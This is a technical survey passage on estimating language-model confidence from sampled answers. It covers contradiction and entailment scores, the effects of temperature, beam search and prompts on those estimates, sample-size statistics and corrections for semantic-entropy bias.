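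### Combining contradiction with exact match

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, combine two ways of counting. For each sampled answer they compute

oᵢ = 0.8 · sᵢ + 0.2 · [yᵢ = y]

where y is the model's original answer and sᵢ is one minus the classifier's probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders. The mean of oᵢ over the samples is their consistency score. They added exact match because they found that contradiction probabilities can be unreliable for one-word answers. Suppose a classifier sees "1928" and "1932" and puts the probability of contradiction at only 0.2. The pair then scores 0.8 on contradiction alone and 0.64 on the combined score. The correction has a price for paraphrases, since "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" can score no more than 0.8 even if the classifier sees no contradiction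 between them.

Chen and Mueller drew their five samples with a different prompt from the one that produced the original answer, so their consistency score is not quite an estimate of the contradiction rate defined above. The new prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning to make the samples vary more. They then computed an overall confidence by weighting the consistency score at 0.7 and the model's assessment of its own answer at 0.3.

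To test such scores, researchers commonly use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Chen and Mueller tried several measures of similarity on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Questions | Word overlap | One minus contradiction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
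| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.650 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.917 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.857 | 0.727 | 0.769 |

Detecting contradictions with an NLI classifier worked clearly better than measuring word overlap on trivia questions, where the same answer can take many forms. Comparing meanings adds little when the answer is a number or a letter. Word overlap did slightly better than contradiction on the mathematics questions, and it beat even the full method on the multiple-choice questions.

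### Contradiction and entailment compared

Lin and colleagues tested entailment, which Chen and Mueller did not, using 20 answers per question from four models on three sets of questions. Entailment gave better results than contradiction. They suggest that answers which entail each other agree, while answers can be mostly meaningless without contradicting each other, as in the plague of Athens example. The choice between entailment, contradiction and word overlap generally mattered more than the formula that turned the similarities into a score.

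Chauhan and colleagues ran a larger comparison on short answers. They put 1,000 questions from each of five datasets to four models and drew 10 further answers to each question. The datasets cover mathematics, reading comprehension and factual knowledge. Averaging their published AUROC values over the five datasets gives these results:

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
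|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Non-contradiction | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, both orders averaged | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Entailment scored higher than non-contradiction in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the same in 8 and lower in 2, and the gap was never more than 0.03. This is probably because short factual questions produce few neutral answers. When nearly every sample either repeats the answer or gives a conflicting one, counting agreement and counting contradictions are nearly equivalent. Exact match did much worse than non-contradiction in one case, scoring 0.53 against 0.74 on GPT-4o mini's answers to a set of mathematics problems.

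Neither non-contradiction nor semantic entropy is reliably better for short answers. Non-contradiction beat entropy in 12 of the 20 combinations, tied in 3 and lost in 5. In an earlier test by Bouchard and Chauhan, using Gemini 1.0 Pro and 15 samples per question, entropy was the best of their text-only scores on four of six datasets and non-contradiction was the best on the other two. They used a different metric, the F1 score, which depends on the chosen cut-off between trusted and distrusted answers.

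The AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, but the size of the score matters when you read it as a probability of being correct. Chauhan and colleagues measured the calibration error, the average gap between a score and the share of answers that are correct at that score. On a mathematics dataset where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 89 per cent of questions correctly, the error was 0.04 for non-contradiction and 0.14 for entailment. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions where it got 31 per cent right, the error was 0.23 for non-contradiction and 0.18 for entailment. Entailment always gives the lower score, which reduces the calibration error when the model's answers are more consistent than accurate and increases it when the model is nearly always right.

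The differences are larger for claims from long answers. Bouchard and colleagues asked five models for biographies and for facts about topics such as chemical elements and mountains. They split each response into single claims, compared each claim with 10 other responses to the same prompt, and graded the claim against Wikipedia. Their entailment score is one-way, so it corresponds to the support rate.

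| Model | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: non-contradiction | Science and geography: entailment | Science and geography: non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Entailment had a higher AUROC than non-contradiction in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.09. A biography can leave out a fact without contradicting it, so many of the samples are neutral, and non-contradiction counts these as support for the claim. But if a detail appears in one biography and none of the other ten, its absence is some evidence that the model made it up. In support of this explanation, Bouchard and colleagues found that the score p_e / (p_e + p_c), which leaves out the neutral probability,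 also did worse than plain entailment in all ten comparisons.

Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the claim scores to rate whole responses, and which score did better depended on the questions. For the biographies, the average entailment score correlated more strongly with the share of correct claims than the average non-contradiction score did (0.56 to 0.73 versus 0.36 to 0.56). For the science and geography questions, non-contradiction did better, though correlations were generally weaker.

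These tests measure how well a score predicts whether a claim is true. If the aim is to predict whether the model would contradict itself when asked again, a neutral answer should count as no contradiction. For short questions with one correct answer, Ĉ works about as well as the support rate for both purposes. For claims from longer texts, or questions with several correct answers, evaluators should report the support rate alongside Ĉ.

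## How the answers are sampled

If a sampling setting sharpens the model's distribution or removes its rarer answers, the average over sampled answers estimates the contradiction rate under the altered distribution, and drawing more answers does not bring it closer to r. Changing the prompt also changes the distribution, and therefore the rate being estimated.

### Temperature and truncation

In the earlier example, three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If each token is a complete answer that contradicts the other two, the true confidence in the top answer is 0.6, but sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the estimate to 0.78.

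Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If three one-token answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then p = 0.7 keeps the first two and discards the third. The estimated confidence in the top answer rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.9 = 0.67.

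| Sampling | Top answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then nucleus, p = 0.7 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two ordinary settings in the last row leave no variation, because at temperature 0.5 the top answer alone passes the threshold. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that plain random sampling is optimal under cross-entropy loss for every true distribution, while temperature scaling is optimal only for uniform or deterministic distributions, which a change of temperature does not alter.

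A low temperature can also reduce the confidence in the model's most likely answer. In the table of Obama's birth years, 1961 had a confidence of 0.65, spread over four wordings, and "1962" was the most probable single string. Suppose each of the six responses starts with a different token and the first token determines the rest. At temperature 0.5, the confidence in 1961 falls to 0.58, and the confidence in 1962 rises from 0.30 to 0.41. Near temperature 0, every sample is "1962", so the confidence in 1961 is 0.

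When answers are several tokens long, applying a temperature T to each token gives different probabilities from raising the probability of each complete wording to the power 1/T. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) calls the first method local annealing and the second global annealing. Suppose one answer has six equally likely wordings that share a first token of probability 0.6, and another answer has a single wording of probability 0.4. At temperature 0.5, local annealing raises the first answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.69, while global annealing lowers it to 0.27. Generation software uses local annealing because exact sampling with global annealing is intractable.

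*HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy on Mistral models at two temperatures and found more hallucinations that looked certain at 0.5 than at 1. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Liu then grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. All the answers fell into one group for 62 per cent of questions at temperature 0.3, 40 per cent at 1 and 38 per cent at 1.5.

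Eikema and colleagues used unbiased sampling because they converted confidence values into words for training data. On their scale, an answer with a confidence of 0.6 gets "likely" and one with 0.3 gets "unlikely". At temperature 0.5, these answers would get "quite likely" and "almost impossible", and a model trained on those sentences would learn to overstate both its confidence and its doubt. The sampled answers also became the training responses, so greedy or truncated decoding would have taught the model to stop giving its rarer answers.

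The N answers used to estimate the contradiction rate need unbiased sampling, but the claim itself can come from any procedure. One of the models trained by Eikema and colleagues kept a faithfulness score between 0.76 and 0.80 whether its responses came from greedy decoding, nucleus sampling or unbiased sampling.

Some methods deliberately vary the temperature. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) pools answers from several temperatures to give any variation more chance to appear. This may help to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the plain average then describes a mixture of temperatures. In the three-answer example, the top answer would average 0.69 in a pool drawn half at temperature 0.5 and half at temperature 1.

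### Beam search

*MetaFaith* reports that its 20 responses per question came from beam search with 20 beams. Beam search extends several partial responses in parallel. At each step, it considers the possible next tokens for all of them and keeps the 20 most probable extended responses. This produces 20 different responses, each with high probability.

Beam search returns each string at most once, so a plain average gives a string of probability 0.5 the same weight as one of probability 0.001. In the three-answer example, three beams would return each answer once and give the top answer a confidence of 0.33. With 20 beams the error can be much larger. If one wording of an answer has probability 0.9 and the other 19 beams return competing answers, the answer gets a confidence of 0.05. If a claim has a total probability of 0.2 but its different wordings fill 15 of the 20 beams, it gets 0.75.

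*MetaFaith* generates its responses with beam search and averages its judge's scores over them without weights. Its confidence values are therefore shares of high-probability strings and do not estimate how often the model's sampled answers would contradict the claim. Adding beams would not help, because the average would move towards a share of all possible strings, each counted equally. A second run would not reveal the problem either, because beam search would return the same strings.

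Beams can give a valid approximation if each one is weighted by its probability. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) compute each weight by dividing the beam's probability by the total for all beams. They used these weights to average entailment scores, and the same weights work for contradictions.

The remaining error comes from the strings that the beams leave out. Let r be the overall contradiction rate, m the total probability of the beams, and r_in and r_out the contradiction rates inside and outside the beam set. Then r = m · r_in + (1 − m) · r_out. The weighted beams give r_in, so their error is (1 − m) · |r_in − r_out|, while N independent draws have a typical error of √(r(1 − r)/N).

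Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beams are more accurate than independent draws whenever m exceeds 1 − 1/(2√N), which is 0.842 for N = 10. Their proof doesn't guarantee this, because it uses the largest possible standard deviation of a single draw where it needs the smallest. For example, if m = 0.85, no beam contradicts the claim and every other string does, the beam estimate is off by 0.15, while an estimate from ten independent draws is typically off by 0.11. The threshold N/(N + 1), or 0.909 for ten beams, does hold, because the variance of a single draw is at least m(1 − m)(r_in − r_out)².

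In a test with 2,000 trivia questions and a small Gemma model, 22.7 per cent of questions reached even the lower threshold. Beams can still beat sampling below that threshold, and in practice they often did. Fadeeva and colleagues measured how well each score identified poor answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six datasets, the simplest weighted-beam score beat its sampling counterpart for all six models, by 0.001 to 0.046. The advantage faded for answers of about seven tokens or more. This test measures how well a score ranks answers, and a score can rank them well without being close to 1 − r.

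Fadeeva and colleagues also object that 30 to 50 per cent of independently sampled short answers are duplicates, which they consider wasted computation. But duplicates are useful for estimating a rate, because they show how common an answer is. Beam search needs the model's token probabilities to provide the same information.

### Steering and reweighting

Weighted beams are related to a general correction called importance weighting. If a procedure draws an answer y with probability q(y) instead of the model's own p(y), the answer counts with weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y):

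Ĉ_w(a) = 1 − Σ wᵢ · [a ⊥ yᵢ] / Σ wᵢ

In the three-answer example, a perfectly representative set of 46 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 contains the first answer 36 times, the second 9 times and the third once. Their weights are 0.77, 1.53 and 4.6, so the weighted counts are 27.6, 13.8 and 4.6. Dividing these counts by their total gives the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The correction works only if every answer the model can give could also appear in the altered sample, so it cannot restore answers that nucleus sampling removed. It also requires knowing both p and q. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) warns that the log-probabilities returned by modern inference software can differ from the distribution it samples from. Using the returned values for both p and q would make every weight 1 and leave the estimate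 uncorrected.

*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) steers the model away from answers it has already given. While the model writes a new answer, an NLI classifier compares the partial text with all earlier answers, and the sampler lowers the probability of tokens that would bring the text close to one of them. The weights p/q then correct the estimate for this change in sampling. Dividing by the sum of the weights leaves a small bias that shrinks as N grows. On four sets of questions, the method matched or beat the alternatives at estimating semantic entropy and a related measure, and it found more distinct meanings with the same number of samples. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) had already combined a search for diverse answers with importance weights.

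Unequal weights add noise because a rare answer with a large weight can dominate the sum. Park and Cho try to reduce this noise with a control variate, an adjustment based on a second quantity that varies with the first. In their printed formula, the adjustment is always zero because it sums weighted deviations from their own weighted mean.

Other methods favor variety over an accurate contradiction rate. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* draws a pool of candidates, weights them, and picks a small set that is both probable and spread out in meaning. The weighted pool could estimate a contradiction rate, but the final set under-represents common answers by design. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) found that requesting several answers in a list, or one after another, gives more variety at similar quality. A list of ten such answers is a single draw from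 a different prompt, so the share that contradicts a claim is not an estimate of r. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use beam search more suitably, to collect plausible rival claims, which it finds more efficiently than independent draws do.

### Using the same answers twice

Even properly sampled answers give a biased estimate if the claim comes from one of them and that answer also counts as evidence. A response doesn't contradict its own claim, so one of the N verdicts is certain to be favourable. Each of the other N − 1 answers is compatible with the claim with probability C. The average estimate is therefore

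[1 + (N − 1) · C] / N = C + (1 − C)/N

With C = 0.30 and N = 10, the inflated estimate is 0.37. The inflation is largest for the least certain claims. With N = 10, a claim that every other answer contradicts still gets 0.10.

When a claim comes from one of the N sampled answers, comparing it with all N inflates the confidence estimate, because the claim always agrees with its own answer. Leave-one-out estimation removes this bias by comparing the claim with only the other N − 1 answers. Eikema and colleagues for this reason compared each of their ten answers with the remaining nine. If a study did count the claim's own answer, its estimate Ĉ can be corrected to (N · Ĉ − 1)/(N − 1). A claim from a separate greedy response needs no correction.

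Using the same samples to choose the most frequent answer and to score it inflates the estimate further, because an answer may win partly by chance. Suppose a model has five equally likely answers, each with a true confidence of 0.20, and is sampled five times. The most frequent answer gets two votes in 67 per cent of cases, three in 26 per cent, four or five in 3 per cent, and only one in the remaining 4 per cent, when all five samples differ. It averages 2.29 votes out of 5, so its estimated confidence averages 0.46.

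Leave-one-out estimation removes only one of the winning answer's votes, so the average is 1.29 out of 4, or 0.32, which is still too high. Choosing the claim with one set of samples and scoring it on a new set brings the average back to 0.20.

Taking more samples also reduces the inflation. Nakkiran and colleagues use the share of the most frequent answer among 50 samples as the model's confidence. With five equally likely answers, that share would average about 0.28, compared with a true probability of 0.2. The inflation almost disappears when one answer is much more likely than the others, because that answer is nearly always the most frequent. The problem therefore mainly affects questions on which the model is least sure.

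### Dependence on the prompt

Matta and colleagues argue that a coherent reasoner must be equally confident under two wordings of a question that mean the same thing, because its beliefs are about the world. But the true contradiction rate can differ between the two wordings.

Confidence estimates vary even when the prompt stays the same, so measuring the effect of rewording it requires a baseline. If the true confidence is 0.5, estimates from two independent sets of 20 answers to the same prompt differ by about 0.13 on average. Some of the average shift of 0.16 that Matta and colleagues found under rewording may therefore be sampling variation. Eikema and colleagues included such a baseline when they compared the distributions of answers from different prompts and models. They found that adding a request to express uncertainty changed a model's answers more than one of their two kinds of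 fine-tuning did.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares the effects of changing a prompt's wording and changing its layout. It asked four models five open-ended survey questions, such as the respondent's occupation or city, with 200 calls per condition at temperature 1. Drawing one of ten paraphrases for each call raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.01 when only spaces and punctuation changed. For one Qwen model asked about occupation, entropy rose from 0.73 to 1.91, roughly the difference between two equally likely answers and seven. Each wording may still produce a narrow range of answers, with a different most common answer, in which case samples from a single prompt would miss most of the variation. The survey questions have no correct answer, so factual questions may be less sensitive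 to wording.

Other measurements concern token probabilities or self-assessment, which respond to wording as well:

| Study | What the researchers reworded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) | Multiple-choice questions | Probabilities of the options correlated below 0.2 on average across paraphrases for every model but one, which exceeded 0.7 |
| *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* | The request to assess a fixed answer | The probability of "true" moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4.0 to 9.1 per cent of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 |

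Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models and found most of them robust to changes in the prompt. They left out methods based on repeated sampling because these did not fit their framework. A contradiction rate could be tested for the same robustness by fixing the claim, sampling answers under each wording of the prompt, and comparing the variation between wordings with the variation within a single wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) has a suitable design, with 30 paraphrases of each question, several versions of the instruction and five decoding settings, but none of those settings samples from the model's unmodified distribution.

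The prompt also includes any system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question. Instructions to be cautious can raise the confidence estimate by making the model refuse to answer more often, because the 2024 rule counts refusals as non-contradictions.

Context can determine the answer. If the prompt includes a document that gives 1930 as the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the model may repeat 1930 in all 20 samples. The confidence of 1.0 then reflects the document and is little evidence of what the model would answer without it. The same happens when the samples continue a conversation in which the model has already answered, or a reasoning trace that has already settled on an answer. Samples meant to measure confidence in a response should start from the prompt as it stood before that response.

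Mentioning a claim in the prompt can affect a model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked a Qwen model separately about ten candidate answers to each trivia question and added up the probabilities it gave that each was correct, after adjusting for overlap between answers. The totals were often above 1, even though at most one of several rival answers can be right, and they were higher on average for questions the model had answered incorrectly. The researchers attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a model with little information about a claim tends to accept it once it appears in the prompt.

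### Post-training narrows the answers

Unbiased sampling reproduces the released model's distribution, which training can narrow. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which often begins with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. They may then use reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

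Liu measured how often all the sampled answers to a question fell into one group. With Qwen3-14B, this happened for 1.0 per cent of questions with the base model and 28.5 per cent with the post-trained one. In a family based on Mistral-7B, it happened for 0.0 per cent with the base model, 1.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 per cent after DPO. A Tülu 3 model trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning reached only 0.5 per cent, so how much post-training narrows the answers depends heavily on the training recipe.

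The absolute figures also depend on the method used to group the answers. Grouping by word pairs gave the 40 per cent reported above for temperature 1, and grouping by a numerical representation of meaning gave 79 per cent. Neither method checks for contradictions, so two sentences that differ only in a date may be put in the same group. This would happen more often with post-trained models if post-training makes phrasing more uniform.

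Nakkiran and colleagues found a related pattern with a different method. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, meaning that the share of samples giving the most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. Post-trained models were mostly overconfident. The DPO version of Mistral-7B was clearly worse calibrated than the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the training objective. Training a model to predict text penalises it for giving an answer too much or too little probability, whereas training it to maximise a reward favours the best-scoring answer even when the model could be wrong.

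Judging by the 38 per cent at temperature 1.5, raising the temperature is a poor remedy, and it also changes the distribution being measured. Developers can instead change how the model is trained. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for correct answers that agree with the other samples and for incorrect answers that disagree with them. This training cut the models' average calibration error over four datasets by up to 57 per cent from its level beforehand.

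## How many samples are needed

Suppose that the judge makes no mistakes, that the N sampled answers are independent, and that the claim comes from a separate response. Each answer then contradicts the claim with the same probability r, and the number of contradictions K follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

P(K = k) = N! / (k! · (N − k)!) · rᵏ · (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

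The expected number of contradictions is N · r, so the estimated rate K/N has the expected value r. The estimate has no bias at any N, even with a single sample, but it can be far off in any one run. One verdict has variance r(1 − r), and averaging N independent verdicts divides the variance by N. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate:

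SE = √(r(1 − r)/N)

Ĉ has the same standard error because it is one minus the estimated rate.

| True contradiction rate r | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. About 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so estimating a rate near 0.5 to within 0.1 takes roughly 100 samples, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes roughly 400. With an imperfect judge, more samples bring the average closer to the judged rate q, which may differ from the true rate.

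The standard error shrinks as r approaches 0 or 1, but near 0 it shrinks more slowly than r does. At r = 0.02 and N = 10, it is about twice r. Ten samples also allow only the estimates 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and at this rate the estimate is 0 in 82 per cent of runs.

### When no answer contradicts the claim

If a model contradicts a claim in a fraction r of its answers, the probability that none of N sampled answers contradicts it is (1 − r)ᴺ. When r is 10 per cent, this probability is 0.35 for ten samples and 0.12 for twenty. An estimated confidence of 1.0 is therefore weak evidence that the model never contradicts the claim.

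To see how weak, one can look for the highest rate that would still produce no contradictions 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit:

r ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If none of N sampled answers contradicts the claim, the 95 per cent upper limit on the contradiction rate is close to 3/N for larger N. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), a paper about fitting models of physical systems, uses the same reasoning to find how many random draws must all pass a stability check. About 3,000 passes with no failures are enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most one draw in a thousand would fail.

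| Samples, with no contradictions | Upper limit on r | Lower limit on C(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.99 |

If "certain" means that at most one answer in a hundred would contradict the claim, using the label requires about 300 samples without a contradiction. Twenty such samples support only a confidence of at least 0.86. In the training data of Eikema and colleagues, nine comparisons without a contradiction were enough to assign a confidence of 1.0. Nine such comparisons show only that r is at most 28 per cent, so some of the answers given the firmest wording must have had a true confidence well below 1.

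### Intervals and priors

The simplest interval for the contradiction rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the estimate itself in place of r in the formula. This fails when K = 0, because the standard error is then 0 and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval instead computes the standard error separately for each candidate value of r. It contains every r that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed share p = K/N. Solving for r gives

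[p + z²/(2N) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, where p = 0.4 and N = 10, the interval for r runs from 0.17 to 0.69, so the estimated confidence of 0.6 is compatible with a true confidence anywhere between 0.31 and 0.83. For a claim with no contradictions in 20 samples, the Wilson interval for r runs from 0 to 0.16.

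Wilson intervals contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time on average, but somewhat less often for some values of r. The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* notes that it guarantees at least the stated coverage for every sample size. It is wider as a result, running from 0.12 to 0.74 for the bridge.

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each contradiction rate is before any sampling. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters α and β act like counts of contradictions and non-contradictions from earlier samples. After K contradictions in N answers, the updated distribution is Beta(α + K, β + N − K), and its mean is

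(α + K) / (α + β + N)

Under the uniform prior (α = β = 1), all contradiction rates are equally plausible. If none of 20 answers contradicts the claim, the updated distribution is Beta(1, 21). Its mean is 1/22 = 0.045, so the estimated confidence is 0.955 instead of 1.0. The 95 per cent upper limit on the contradiction rate is 0.13.

The prior introduces a bias because it pulls every estimate towards its own mean, m = α/(α + β):

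bias = (m − r) · (α + β) / (α + β + N)

With the uniform prior and N = 10, the bias is zero at r = 0.5 and 0.083 at r = 0. The prior also makes the estimates vary less between runs. The typical error falls from 0.16 to 0.13 at r = 0.5, but rises from 0.04 to 0.09 at r = 0.02. A uniform prior is therefore a poor choice for easy questions, where most claims have rates near zero.

One can instead fit the prior to the contradiction rates across a whole dataset. Suppose this gives Beta(0.2, 0.8), which has a mean of 0.2 but puts much of its weight near zero. After ten answers without a contradiction, the estimated rate is 0.018, compared with 0.083 under the uniform prior. But the estimated confidence in a claim then depends on which other questions are in the dataset.

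### Thresholds, bins and logarithms

An unbiased estimate of r can still bias later calculations. Errors above and below the true rate cancel when the estimates are averaged, but they may not cancel if the estimates are first thresholded, binned or converted to logarithms.

Suppose half the claims in a dataset have a true confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.80, so the share with a confidence of at least 0.9 is 50 per cent. With ten samples per claim, a claim is counted in that share if at most one answer contradicts it. On average, 91 per cent of the first group and 38 per cent of the second are counted, which gives a measured share of 64 per cent. The measured share averages 57 per cent with 20 samples per claim and is close to 50 with 100, but adding more claims doesn't reduce the error.

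Sorting claims into bins by estimated confidence has a similar effect. In the same dataset with N = 10, claims with an estimate of 1.0 have an average true confidence of only 0.93, because some reached the top bin by chance. This affects faithfulness scores that group claims by confidence. One remedy is to use half of each claim's samples to sort the claims and the other half to estimate the average confidence in each bin.

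The average of log Ĉ is lower than the logarithm of the average Ĉ, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. If Ĉ is 0.4 half of the time and 0.6 the other half, it averages 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −0.71. The gap is larger near zero. If every sampled answer contradicts the claim, Ĉ is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, so any score that uses log Ĉ needs a prior or some other adjustment.

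### Why entropy runs low

The text-only ("plug-in") estimate of semantic entropy is too low on average. The observed share of each meaning is unbiased, but calculating entropy from those shares involves a logarithm, which introduces the bias. Suppose a model gives two meanings with equal probability, so the true entropy is 0.69. Two samples agree half of the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half of the time, giving 0.69, so the estimate averages 0.35. With ten samples, it averages 0.64.

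The bias grows with the number of meanings, because a small sample misses some of them. For ten equally likely meanings the true entropy is 2.30, but the plug-in estimate from ten samples averages 1.77. The contradiction rate does not have this problem, because every answer with a rival meaning counts as one contradiction, whichever meaning it has. If the ten meanings all conflict, the true contradiction rate for any one of them is 0.9, and the estimate from ten samples also averages 0.9.

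McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the bias on real answers and tried to correct it. The semantic alphabet size is the number of different meanings a model could produce for a prompt, including those missing from the sample. They estimated it with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If f₁ meanings appear exactly once among N sampled answers, the Good–Turing estimate of the sample's coverage is 1 − f₁/N. The estimated alphabet size is the number of observed meanings, k, divided by this coverage.

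For example, an earlier set of ten answers gave 1961 six times and four other years once each. Here k = 5 and f₁ = 4, so the coverage is 0.6 and the estimated alphabet size is 5/0.6 = 8.3. The Chao-Shen correction multiplies each observed share by the coverage, then gives extra weight to rare meanings to account for other rare meanings the sample missed. It raises the estimated entropy from 1.23 to 1.84.

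The Good–Turing formula fails if all N answers differ, because the coverage is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with Lin and colleagues' estimate of the alphabet size, which is based on how strongly the answers entail each other. The "hybrid" method uses the larger of the two estimates, or Lin and colleagues' alone if all the answers differ.

They tested the corrections on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The true entropy is unknown, so they substituted the entropy of 100 answers. The table gives the mean squared error of estimates from ten answers by Google's Gemma-2.

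| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| POTATO (questions with many right answers) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The hybrid estimate had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Still, an error of 0.78 on BioASQ means the estimate is typically off by about 0.9, when the plug-in entropy of ten answers can be at most 2.30. The benchmark of 100 answers probably runs slightly low too, since it has the same kind of bias. The correction can also overshoot. For three POTATO questions, another model gave almost the same answer every time, but a rare alternative appeared among the first ten samples, and the corrected estimate was far too high.

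*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen meanings. The method takes a trial value for the missing mass, divides it equally among an estimated number of unseen meanings, and scales down the shares of the observed meanings so that the total remains one. It then uses this distribution to calculate the expected missing mass for a sample of the same size. The final estimate is the trial value that equals the calculated one.

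The simulations compared entropy estimators on 72 distributions with 2 to 50 categories, using ten samples at a time. For uniform distributions with more than ten categories, the root-mean-square error was 1.39 for the plug-in estimate, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. With ten categories or fewer, the errors were 0.33, 0.26 and 0.25. SENECA had the lowest error in all eight families of distributions when there were more categories than samples. It still has some bias, and no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general.

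The improvement mostly disappears when the aim is to detect wrong answers. McCabe and Huang applied the estimators to ten answers per question from five models on six datasets. SENECA and four other corrected estimators had a higher average AUROC than the usual versions of semantic entropy, but their averages differed by at most about 0.00055. A correction can move most scores in the same direction without changing their order much, and only the order affects the AUROC.

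### Do 10 or 20 samples suffice?

Studies that vary the number of samples mostly measure how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. This separation improves a lot with the first few samples and less after that. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) used agreement between answers as the confidence score for three reasoning models. On psychology questions, the average AUROC was 0.633 with two samples, 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight. Combining agreement between two samples with the models' stated confidence gave 0.755, higher than agreement among eight samples alone.

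Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, compared plug-in semantic entropy with a Bayesian estimate. Averaged over three models and four datasets, the AUROC of the plug-in version rose from 0.68 with two samples to 0.76 with five, while that of the Bayesian version rose from 0.75 to 0.78. The Bayesian version does better with few samples because it also uses the token probabilities of each answer and a prior for the number of meanings, which they fitted to 200 other questions.

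Scores for whole passages can need even fewer samples. Manakul and colleagues ranked 238 passages by how well other samples supported them. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.783 with 20 samples and 0.764 with four. Each passage score averages about eight sentence scores, which removes some of the noise.

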